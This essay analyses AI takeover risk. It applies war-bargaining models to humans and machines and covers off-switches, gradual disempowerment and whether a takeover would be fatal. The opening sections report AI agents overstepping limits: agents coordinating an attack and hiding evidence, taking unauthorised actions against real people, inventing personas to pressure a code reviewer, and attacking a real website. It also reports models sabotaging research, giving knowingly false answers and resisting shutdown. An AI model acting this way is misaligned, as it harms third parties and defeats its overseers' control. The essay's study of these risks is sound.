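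The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents, but this share is not a measure of how willing a typical agent would have been. Most agents may never have come across the message board, and the vast majority of those using it at the height of the attack joined in. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI systems to help analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

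### Other incidents of 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

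Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the reviewer who had to approve it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

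AISI thinks that the agents acted as they did to complete the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agents always knew that they were dealing with real people.

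That last doubt matters more in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed after reviewing its cybersecurity tests. Three of its models had taken part, the earliest in April, without the usual filters but with their normal safety training. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and may have mistaken the company for a fictional one.

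Lynch and colleagues mention a smaller, real-world case. A volunteer who helps run a software project rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to try to change his mind.

### Instrumental goals, assigned tasks and faulty tests

In the July attack, the agents acquired allies and information and tried to hide the evidence, although nobody had asked them to. People who expect machines to seek power can cite this as an example of instrumental goals. Their theory applies to ordinary tasks as well, so the reply that the agents were only trying to pass a test is true but hardly an objection.

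The agents had a short, bounded goal, which was to pass a test, and they had little use for anything that would not help them do so. None of these studies or incidents has revealed a long-term, open-ended goal that would give a machine a strong reason to take over. In the shutdown experiments, even the models that resisted most almost always complied once the instructions were clear enough.

No single explanation covers all the evidence. Single-minded pursuit of an assigned task explains the shutdown experiments and most of what happened in July, but not why Gemini sabotaged the research it was supposed to be doing or why Claude models gave answers they knew to be wrong. In the Gemini and Claude experiments, the models acted against their instructions for the sake of values they had presumably acquired in training.

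Faulty tests clearly played a part as well. Some tasks were impossible, some instructions conflicted, and one supposed simulation was connected to the real internet. Better tests would probably have prevented some of the incidents. But people also give impossible tasks and confusing instructions in ordinary work, and as companies use more agents, more of them will receive such tasks and instructions.

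Calling the behaviour a by-product of training is less reassuring than it may sound, since a dangerous goal would also be a by-product of training. It would help to know which parts of training are responsible. Anthropic has partly answered this for blackmail. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether misbehaviour like that of the July agents can be traced to particular training runs, and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause.

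### What weak machines cannot show

None of this is evidence that machines would start a war or exterminate people. The attack on Hugging Face was hostile and well coordinated, but it was not violent, and it wound down within days as the agents' runs ended. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alarm. Some models in the 2025 study took actions that would have led to a fictional executive's death, but no agent in the real incidents tried to kill anyone or gain lasting control over people. The rates measured in these tests are also not estimates of the chance of war. For example, an 80% rate of blackmail in a story written to invite it is almost no help in predicting how often a machine would attack humanity.

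The fact that no AI system has tried to take over is not reassuring either. Present systems would almost certainly fail, so even one that badly wanted power would have reason to wait.

Researchers can try to get around this by putting a model in a fictional world where it could win. But the model has to believe the fiction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro already suspected a test in more than half of its runs. A machine strong enough to have a real chance of taking over would probably be harder to fool.

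## Why war can happen although both sides would lose by it

Even a machine with a real chance of defeating humanity, and a use for what people own, would have a reason for peace, because war destroys power stations, ports and chip factories that both sides want. The two sides could share what a war would destroy, so some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting would.

States also lose by fighting each other, yet they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon called this the central puzzle about war. Leaders may be irrational, or they may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon wanted to know why leaders who did weigh those losses might still fight. Political scientists call his approach the bargaining model of war, and Simon Goldstein applied it to humans and AI in the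 journal *AI and Society* in 2025.

### The range of possible bargains

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. But either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

In Goldstein's version, machines and humans are in conflict over resources worth 1. The machines' chance of winning a war is *p*, and war destroys a share *d* of the resources. The winner takes what remains, so the machines expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war and humans expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides prefer peace if the machines' share is between

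*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The machines would do better by fighting if their share were below the lower limit, and humans would if it were above the upper limit. (The preprint of Goldstein's article misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what humans expect from war, not the most they would concede.) If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, and the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The range is always *d* wide because *d* is the amount that war would destroy and the two sides can divide if they keep the peace.

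This argument for peace is broader than Lovelock's or the one from trade, because it applies even if machines don't need people for anything, as long as war would cause some loss. It assumes that neither side likes gambling with everything it has, and that the sides can divide whatever they are quarrelling over.

Fearon thinks that few issues are truly indivisible, since one side can buy out the other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or the two can hold a lottery, as Mafia dons have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Control of the world's future looks more like a throne, which only one side can occupy. But the political scientist Robert Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even then, a lottery with the same odds as the war would be better than fighting, because the winner would take the throne undamaged. The loser, however,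 would still have an army and might refuse to accept the result.

Two sides that both reason well would therefore go to war only if they disagreed about how the war would turn out or could not trust each other to keep a bargain.

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose again that war would destroy a fifth of the resources. The machines believe they have an 80% chance of winning, while humans put the machines' chance at 50%. The machines expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, of the resources from war, so they will demand at least that much. Humans expect 0.4 from war, so they will offer at most 0.6, which is less than the machines will accept.

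A bargain is impossible when the machines' estimate of their chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of that same chance by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points in this case. If war would destroy half of everything, two sides both certain of victory could still accept an equal split. But if it would destroy only 1%, a disagreement of little more than one percentage point could rule out a deal.

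Fearon points out that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, and that both sides could gain by sharing what they know. But each side also wants good terms, so a weak side has reason to claim to be strong, and nobody has much reason to believe such claims. A strong side may have to hide its strength in order to use it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians might have conceded more if they had known this too, but telling them would have helped them prepare.

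A machine could be in Japan's position if it found a software flaw that would let it disable a country's power grid. It could prove that it had this ability by describing the flaw or using it, but people would then repair it.

Goldstein gives several reasons why the outcome of a human–machine war would be unusually hard to predict. No such war has ever been fought. We can't work out a machine's chance of victory from its score on a test of AI abilities, and developers have little insight into how their systems will pursue a goal. Some weapons that kill people would not harm a machine.

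He acknowledges that two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, but he expects machines to analyse evidence differently from people. He also expects many people to keep thinking of AI systems as docile tools. Those people would put their own chance of victory at 100% and see nobody to bargain with. Machines can be wrong about people too. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were worried about a check on their answers that OpenAI apparently didn't have.

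People can copy a machine and test it thousands of times, an advantage no state has had over a rival. This would bring the two sides' estimates closer together, but only if the machine showed its real abilities in the tests.

Two sides can also agree about who would win but misjudge how much the other is willing to suffer. Fearon shows that a side unsure of this often does best by making a demand that carries some risk of war, because a bigger demand brings more if the other side gives in. Warnings may not help, because the other side may not believe them. In July 1914, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A few days later, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. People might similarly disbelieve a machine that warned them not to retrain it.

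*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance.

### When one side is getting stronger

Powell doubts that ignorance explains every war. After a few years of civil war, the fighters usually have a good idea of each other's strength, yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. Even with perfect information, two sides may fight because one cannot trust the other to keep a bargain.

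Suppose there are two rounds, and the resources are worth 1 in each. Humans have an 80% chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 10% chance in the second, because the machines are improving. A war in the first round destroys a fifth of each round's resources, and the winner keeps the rest.

Attacking in the first round is worth 0.8 × 1.6, or 1.28, to humans. If they wait, they can get at most everything in the first round, which is worth 1. In the second round, they could expect only 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08, from a war, so machines that can set the terms have no reason to offer them more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, so they attack in the first round.

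Both sides lose by war, because it leaves resources worth only 1.6, while peace preserves 2. If humans got 1.5 over the two rounds and the machines got 0.5, humans would do better than the 1.28 they expect from war, and the machines would do better than their 0.32. But humans can get at most 1 in the first round, so they would have to wait for the rest until the second, when the machines could keep 0.92 and nobody could force them to give up more. Even if the machines sincerely wanted this deal today, humans could put little trust in their promise, because the machines would have no reason to keep it later.

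The result depends partly on who sets the later terms. If humans could set them, they could keep 0.28 in the second round, and peace would be worth 1.28 to them, the same as war.

Historians have long recognised that fear of a rival's growing power can lead to war. Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the view that Germany fought in 1914 to stop Russia from becoming relatively stronger.

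In this kind of war, humans have a motive to start the fighting and the machines would rather wait, so war could break out even if the machines were peaceful. Humans might begin with something that hardly looks like war, such as shutting down a data centre, and a machine that expected this might strike first.

Goldstein expects machines to grow more powerful because developers keep training AI systems with more data and computing power, because some abilities appear suddenly as systems get larger, and because AI systems may do more of the work of improving AI. Each such improvement could speed up the next, making the shift in power large and fast. But a machine that suddenly did much better on tests would not necessarily become much more likely to win a war, because winning also depends on robots, factories and electricity, which take longer to build up.

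A smaller shift need not lead to war. In the example, a peaceful bargain is possible if humans expect to have at least a 35% chance of victory in the second round. Powell also considers a single shift followed by a very long future that both sides care about. In that case, the declining side attacks if its chance of victory is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth (*d* = 0.2), this threshold is 25 percentage points, the same as before.

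Whether gradual progress in AI would be safe depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose there are 100 rounds and humans' chance of victory falls from 80% to 10% over the first ten. War at the start is worth 64 to humans. If the machines set the later terms, peace is worth at most about 17, because humans get at most everything in the first ten rounds and 0.08 in each of the other ninety. Humans would still attack if they cared equally about all 100 rounds, but not if they cared mainly about the next few. Real governments often care mainly about the near future. Slow change also gives people time to find a way to make the machines' promises binding, or to stop the machines from getting stronger.

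### Bargaining over the off-switch

Some disputes are about power itself. Goldstein mentions two that humans and machines are likely to have: whether machines may improve themselves, and whether people may keep an off-switch. If people let a machine improve itself a little, it will be in a better position to demand more. If the machine accepts an off-switch, people can back up any later demand by threatening to shut it down. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have a decisive military advantage.

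Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would cause a limited shift in power. But a later model of Fearon's, which Powell describes, suggests that small concessions need not lead to war. In this model, two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight if each small gain in territory changes the balance of power only slightly. The rising state keeps asking for a little more, but never so much that the other would do better by fighting. War becomes possible when one concession would change the balance suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might.

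An off-switch is like the mountain pass because it either works or it doesn't, whereas a machine can improve itself in small steps. People might allow each step because it wasn't worth fighting over. That may prevent a war, but they might find at the end that they can no longer decide their own future.

An off-switch can also give an advantage to whoever acts first. People might cut the power before a machine has copied itself elsewhere, or the machine might disable the switch before they reach it. Suppose that each side would have a 65% chance of winning if it struck first, and that war would again destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side then expects a surprise attack to yield 0.52 of the original resources on average, and no division can give both sides that much. Yet if each is equally likely to strike first, war is worth only 0.4 to each, less than the half each could have had by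 keeping the peace. Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma involves the same temptation. Machines' speed makes it more dangerous, because people would also have to decide quickly and would make more mistakes.

DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. For example, a system might hand over its future decisions to a successor whose goals had been altered so that it would keep the commitment, and let the other side inspect that successor. If this worked, people would have much less reason to attack a machine merely because it was getting stronger.

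But DiGiovanni describes two AI systems bargaining with each other. To trust a machine's promise, people would have to understand its inner workings well enough to know that the promise was genuine and covered everything the machine might do. The machine would want a guarantee in return, but people cannot alter their own goals or easily bind future governments. Commitments can also cause conflict. In DiGiovanni's model, one system may bind itself to accept no less than 50% of a resource while the other binds itself to demand 70%, so no split satisfies both.

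### Keeping a war limited

A war need not threaten everyone's survival. China and the United States fought each other in Korea without trying to conquer each other's territory. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, thinks such restraint depends on focal points, which are solutions that stand out to both sides even without discussion. If several people must silently choose the same number above zero to win a prize, they tend to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons can stand out in the same way.

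Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by doing what the other does. With these numbers, limiting the war is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Limits on warfare are easier to maintain when each side can retaliate in kind. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued in 1962 for aiming at an enemy's forces rather than its civilians, because this would give the enemy a reason to spare American cities. Machines may have no civilians or cities that people could offer to spare. They are immune to disease, so people could not threaten to answer an engineered virus with another virus. Some data centres may also be inside cities, where people could not easily attack them without killing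 many of their own side. A machine that could kill people with a weapon harmless to itself, and expected no restraint from them, would have little reason to stop short of extermination.

Machines might still recognise some limits in war, since they learn from human writing, which often describes them. In Payne's simulated crises, language models often used tactical nuclear weapons but rarely chose all-out nuclear war. However, the models were playing human leaders, who had cities to lose. Machines would also have things to protect, such as data centres and power stations, and Goldstein proposes deliberately making their situation more like that of humans, for instance by giving AI systems a territory.

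### More than two sides

The bargaining model has two sides, but there will be many AI systems, and humans have never acted as a single group. Goldstein replies that machines would not need a government to fight a war, since even a loose collection of agents could fight like guerrillas. Most wars today are civil wars, and he thinks one involving machines might begin in a weak state.

Machines could still have trouble acting together. Schelling observed that a mob of twenty can fail to overpower one man with six bullets if its members cannot coordinate. AI systems that think in very different ways might have the same problem, but the July attack is a reason not to rely on that. In that attack, hundreds of agents divided up the work even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

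Divisions among humans make a preventive war against all machines less likely. A country growing rich from its AI systems might refuse to join an attack on them, or might even defend them. A war could have alliances of humans and machines on both sides.

But these divisions also make bargains harder to keep. If one government promised a machine not to shut it down, the promise would not bind a rival government or the company that owned the servers. With more groups, there are also more pairs that might go to war, and a single war could cause a catastrophe.

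Leaders may also have their own reasons for war. Powell shows that a faction in power may reject a settlement that would benefit its country if winning a war would help it stay in office. Goldstein worries that politicians will blame AI for lost jobs and start a conflict with it to distract the public. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers started the 1982 Falklands War as a similar distraction. A machine's interest in peace would not prevent a war that began this way.

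### Deterrence and its cost

People could also try to make war so destructive that neither side would start one. If war destroyed two-fifths of the resources in the two-round example instead of one-fifth, an early attack would be worth only 0.96 to humans. Peace could be worth up to 1.06 to them, so they would have no reason to attack first. The United States and the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to make a war between them ruinous, and they never fought one, though both grew much stronger during the Cold War.

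To deter a machine, people would have to be able to destroy something it valued, and it would have to believe that they would do it. Such a threat is harder to believe if people depend on the same thing. Wrecking every power station would harm a machine that needed electricity, but it would also kill a great many people.

Deterrence also costs money every year, while a successful war would end the expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or lead to a form of dictatorship. He was worried about paying for deterrence forever, though Powell notes that he apparently believed it would work.

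In Powell's model, if both sides care a great deal about the future, at least one of them prefers war when their combined defence spending exceeds what a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of all resources, for example, their combined spending would have to exceed a fifth. This threshold is lower if a side can gain an advantage by rearming and attacking. The United States kept paying to keep up with the Soviet Union and did not attack it, so the expense need not lead to war. But keeping up with a machine economy that doubled every year or two would be much more expensive.

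### When one side is much stronger

Even when the bargaining model predicts peace, the terms may be bad for humans. Suppose the machines have a 99% chance of victory and war would destroy 1% of the resources. Both sides would then do better with peace than with war only if the machines got between 98.01% and 99.01% of the resources, leaving humans with about 1 to 2%. That share of a much larger economy might be enough for people to live well, but they would have almost no power to protect it.

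This peace would also be fragile. If the machines put their chance of victory at 99% and humans put it at 97%, no bargain would look better than war to both sides. As the machines' chance of victory approaches certainty and the cost of war approaches zero, the bargaining range and the humans' share both shrink toward zero.

The philosopher David Hume considered such an inequality from the stronger side in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but we would not owe them justice, so they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. In his view, the rules of justice and property exist because they are useful to the people who follow them, and we would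 gain nothing by following them with creatures that could not resist.

*Hume on Resentment* observes that these creatures could obey orders and resent their position, but would have no part in the conventions that create rights. If machines became powerful enough, people would be in the same position. Their complaints might be fully justified, but the machines would lose nothing by ignoring them.

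Hume compared the creatures to animals, and he also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted the Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to the Indians. He said they then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". His word "imagine" suggests that they exaggerated the difference. A machine could make the same mistake and treat people as helpless while they could still do it serious harm.

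Hume's other example is more encouraging. He noted that men in many nations had enough force to deny women all property, but he thought women commonly won a share of men's rights by using tact and charm to break up the men's alliance against them. Weaker parties can sometimes gain by persuading and dividing the stronger one. People might try this with machines whose goals differed from one another's, or that cared what people thought of them. But if the machines were united and indifferent to what people thought, people's only protection would be the machines' compassion, just as Hume's imaginary creatures had only the compassion of humans.

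## Would humans survive the loss of control?

People could end up in the position of Hume's creatures without losing a war, by gradually handing over control to machines. The machines might then have no reason to kill anyone, or they might kill everyone as a side effect of doing something else.

### Losing control without a fight

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and coauthors describe this peaceful route in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people tolerably well today, partly because people vote, shop, strike and sue, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even selfish managers and rulers have to keep many people alive and reasonably content. Machines that could do people's work would remove that need.

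The economy might change first. A firm replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, then its managers because AI decides faster, and its rivals have to do the same or go out of business. As human labour loses its value, people whose only income is wages lose their spending power, and with it their influence over what firms make.

A government funded mainly by taxes on machine-run companies is a little like one funded mainly by oil. It doesn't depend on its citizens' earnings, so it has less reason to educate them or ask their opinion. If machines also do the work of the army and the police, a ruler doesn't have to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

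Culture is a less obvious case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly critical response, praises the observation that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A sect that persuaded its members to give up farming would not last long. But if machines grew the food and made most of the films, news and conversation, ideas that harmed people could spread without ruining the groups that held them.

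These changes can happen without any machine wanting power, and each makes the others harder to reverse. Citizens without an income have little political influence, so they struggle to get laws that would give them an income, and the machine-made news may persuade them that nothing is wrong.

### Who would be left in charge

The main criticism is that this process would take power away from most people but not from everyone. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income from their work goes to their human owners, and governments can tax it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a president or the head of an AI company could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and that there would be few enough such people to agree on a way to prevent it. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their machines competed, and collect the winnings afterwards. On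 this view, the likely result is a small group of people ruling everyone else. The critique's guess is that if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that competition would force even powerful people to give up control. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as strong as possible, while a rival gives its AI the same goal but requires that its directors stay in charge. If checking with the directors takes hours and the AIs can decide in seconds, the first company wins, but its directors no longer run it.

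This shows that people would stop making the decisions, but not that they would lose the profits or the right to change course. An owner can leave every decision to a loyal machine, just as an investor can leave a portfolio to a fund manager. So the critique succeeds if the machines are loyal, but is weaker if they are slightly disloyal. In the critique's own scenario of slight disloyalty, some twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that pursue their own aims when they can get away with it. Customers get used to this and adopt beliefs that excuse it, such as that nobody has the right to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Flattering systems sell better than truthful ones. Sensible people closely control their machines, but they start fewer companies and own less of the economy each year.

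Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would not put up with losing control to machines. He criticises Kulveit's scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation and surveillance build up until society collapses. In both, every feedback makes the danger worse, and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička compares people's reaction to AI with a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expected to lose control to machines might cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, long before the machines could take control.

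Resistance makes quiet disempowerment less likely but raises the risk of violence. If some people attacked data centres and others defended the machines that paid their dividends, a gradual loss of control could lead to the kind of war it was supposed to avoid.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long after losing control in this way. This goes beyond the claim that humans would lose control, and it depends on what the machines would do with people they did not need.

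### Is it possible to kill everyone?

In 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who worked on it, explained in Scientific American that killing everyone would be harder than people tend to think. Humans are numerous and adaptable and live almost everywhere, so a disaster that killed most of them would probably leave survivors. The study did not rule out extinction.

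Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that most of the difficulty of killing everyone disappears once a machine is in control. It could trick a few people into making weapons, or order some people to kill others. Past genocides required no advanced technology. The machine also wouldn't need to finish quickly, because a century later it could still hunt down survivors who hid from the first attack.

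The reply is right about machines that already have full control, since only their motives would limit what they did to people. But RAND's obstacles still matter for a machine that tries to exterminate people to gain control, because it would have to succeed while people could still resist.

### Why machines in control might kill people

Machines might kill people because people would still be dangerous to them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might rival the first. He thinks it would be easier to get rid of people than to watch them all closely enough to prevent them from building it.

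Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, answers that watching humans would take very few resources. Several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with that person's own body. This seems right for a machine that controls a whole planet's industry. A weaker machine might not have the resources for guards, and for that reason Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects more deaths if the machines that take over are only just strong enough to do it. They might need to start a pandemic to take control or to keep it. Earlier failed attempts by other machines could also kill many people. But a machine that needed human allies for a while would have a reason to kill fewer people.

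People could also die because machines wanted the resources that keep people alive. Soares mentions the energy stored in living things. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release only roughly as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth in a day and a half. A machine that cared only about energy might still take it, but it would hardly be the machine's main source.

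Heat is a bigger danger. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, as Binder thinks the output of a fully automated economy could, it would reach about 20,000 terawatts in ten years, or 17% of the absorbed sunlight. If that energy came from nuclear reactors or from collectors in space, the formula for the Earth's temperature implies a warming of about 10 °C, before any feedbacks. The average temperature would then be about 25 °C. That would be disastrous for human farming even if neither side attacked the other, but it is well below the 47 °C that Lovelock thought dangerous for machines.

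In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more important cause of death than any need for the energy in living things. He worries even more about conflict among the machines. A machine that slowed down to protect the Earth might lose a war to one that did not, so even machines that would rather spare people might not be able to take that risk.

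### A little sunlight

Some optimists reply that space is full of energy and metal, so machines could leave the Earth alone. The cost does look tiny. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, and the Earth blocks a disc with its own radius, *R*. The share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

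or less than half a billionth. Machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could keep all the rest and still leave the Earth its daylight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this in "The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight" (2024). Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion. Arnault could afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he would want to. In the same way, a machine that wanted as much energy as possible and cared nothing for people would be slightly better off taking Earth's sunlight too.

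Yudkowsky adds that if machines did care about people, the size of the solar system wouldn't matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts, which is around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The gap in the collectors would also take some work, because the Earth moves. A permanent opening along its whole orbit would give up about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, nearly a hundred thousand times as much as the Earth receives. To lose less energy, the machines would have to tilt each collector out of the way as the Earth passed, for as long as people lived there. This would still take little of their resources, but they would have to do it deliberately.

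This decisively answers the argument that the solar system is big, which Yudkowsky says is all he meant it to refute. One may still object that Arnault is an odd comparison, because people would be asking to keep what they already have. If Arnault took over a small firm and its founder asked for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving, Arnault might well agree. But he would do so out of human sympathy or concern for his reputation, and whether a machine would have any such motive is the point in dispute.

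### Caring a little

Christiano and Greenblatt accept that a completely indifferent machine with full control would probably kill everyone, but they doubt that a machine would be that indifferent. Sparing people would take so few of its resources that even a very slight preference for keeping them alive could be enough.

Christiano and Greenblatt think that taking care not to wreck the Earth would mainly delay the machines' expansion into space. Christiano estimates a delay of perhaps a month, and Greenblatt thinks it would very likely be less than a year. If the machines had ten billion years ahead of them, a month would be less than a hundred-billionth of that time. Greenblatt estimates that they would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually reach.

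People spend more than a trillionth of their resources on things they barely care about. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and Christiano notes that humanity would pay far more than that each year to show respect to gods that most people think do not exist, or to have fictional characters treated well. He doesn't see how anyone can be confident that a machine would have no such minor concerns, especially about the species that made it.

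Yudkowsky thinks humans became kind through an unusual history that machines will not share. Our ancestors traded favours in small groups, lived mostly among relatives and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If many separate causes made humans kind, kindness is less likely to be a fluke, and training may give machines other causes to be kind. Developers train AI systems on the writings of people who are often kind, and reward the systems for treating users well.

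Neither Christiano nor Soares has much evidence, since humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species. Christiano's argument makes it hard to be nearly certain that a machine would be totally indifferent to humans. It gives less reason to think the machine would care in a way that people would like, and Soares is most persuasive on this point. He compares the machine to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature so much that little of the original was left. A machine with a slight fondness for something like humans might likewise replace them with creatures it preferred. It might also have other slight preferences, such as a taste for having power over the weak, that would make survival worse than death.

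Even machines that prefer to keep people alive might not preserve the planet. Greenblatt imagines machines that boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or that scan people's brains and run them as computer programs, which might take only a trillionth of the machines' resources.

### Curiosity and rewards from others

Shulman suggests that living humans might be useful to science. A machine studying how civilisations arise, or what the makers of other machines might be like, would have only one example close at hand. But curiosity is weak protection for eight billion people, because a few thousand might be enough to study, or good records might do instead. The cyborg scientists Lovelock imagines would not need many humans to exhibit either.

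A machine might also spare people because some other powerful agent would reward it for doing so. If it expanded through space, it might meet aliens, or machines that aliens had built, and some of them might care what had happened to humanity and reward the machine for keeping people alive. They might also be wary of dealing with a machine that had killed its makers.

Christiano and Greenblatt think rewards could encourage kindness even between agents that never meet. Suppose some civilisation keeps control of its machines and becomes very rich. It could run simulations in which an AI believes it has defeated its makers, and give resources to the AIs that then behave kindly. An AI that had really won could not rule out being in one of these simulations. If kindness took only a billionth of its resources, it might decide to be kind just in case.

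Soares finds arguments of this type confused, though he accepts it's plausible that machines might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. A reader of Redwood Research's notes objects that the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for losing them. Relying on rewards from beings that nobody has detected would be unwise. But even a small chance of such rewards could matter to a forecast, because preserving humans would take so little of the machines' resources.

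### Putting numbers on survival

Greenblatt turns these considerations into estimates for a world in which misaligned machines have already seized effectively all power. He thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and roughly a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The machines might be impatient, so that a month's delay mattered to them. They might be locked in competition with one another. Or they might never get round to it, as people often fail to do small, cheap things that they would quite like to do. (Impatient machines would at least be readier to accept a deal.)

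After also allowing for machines that care more about people and machines with no wish to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial growth would kill everyone at about 15%. He adds about 4% for machines that want people dead, and about 5% for extinction through the takeover itself if industrial growth has not already caused it. In total, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover, and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. He counts scanning people's brains against their will as death.

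These are rough guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut it to 20%. Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. The result also depends heavily on the chance that machines would care even slightly, which Greenblatt puts at 85%. The reader who doubted the aliens puts it at no more than 10 to 15%. With that figure, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough would fall from about 70% to about 10%.

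Survey questions about AI risk differ from this one because they don't assume that machines have taken over. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. When asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16%. When the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen, so its probability ought to be lower. Its higher median suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone an expert forecaster.

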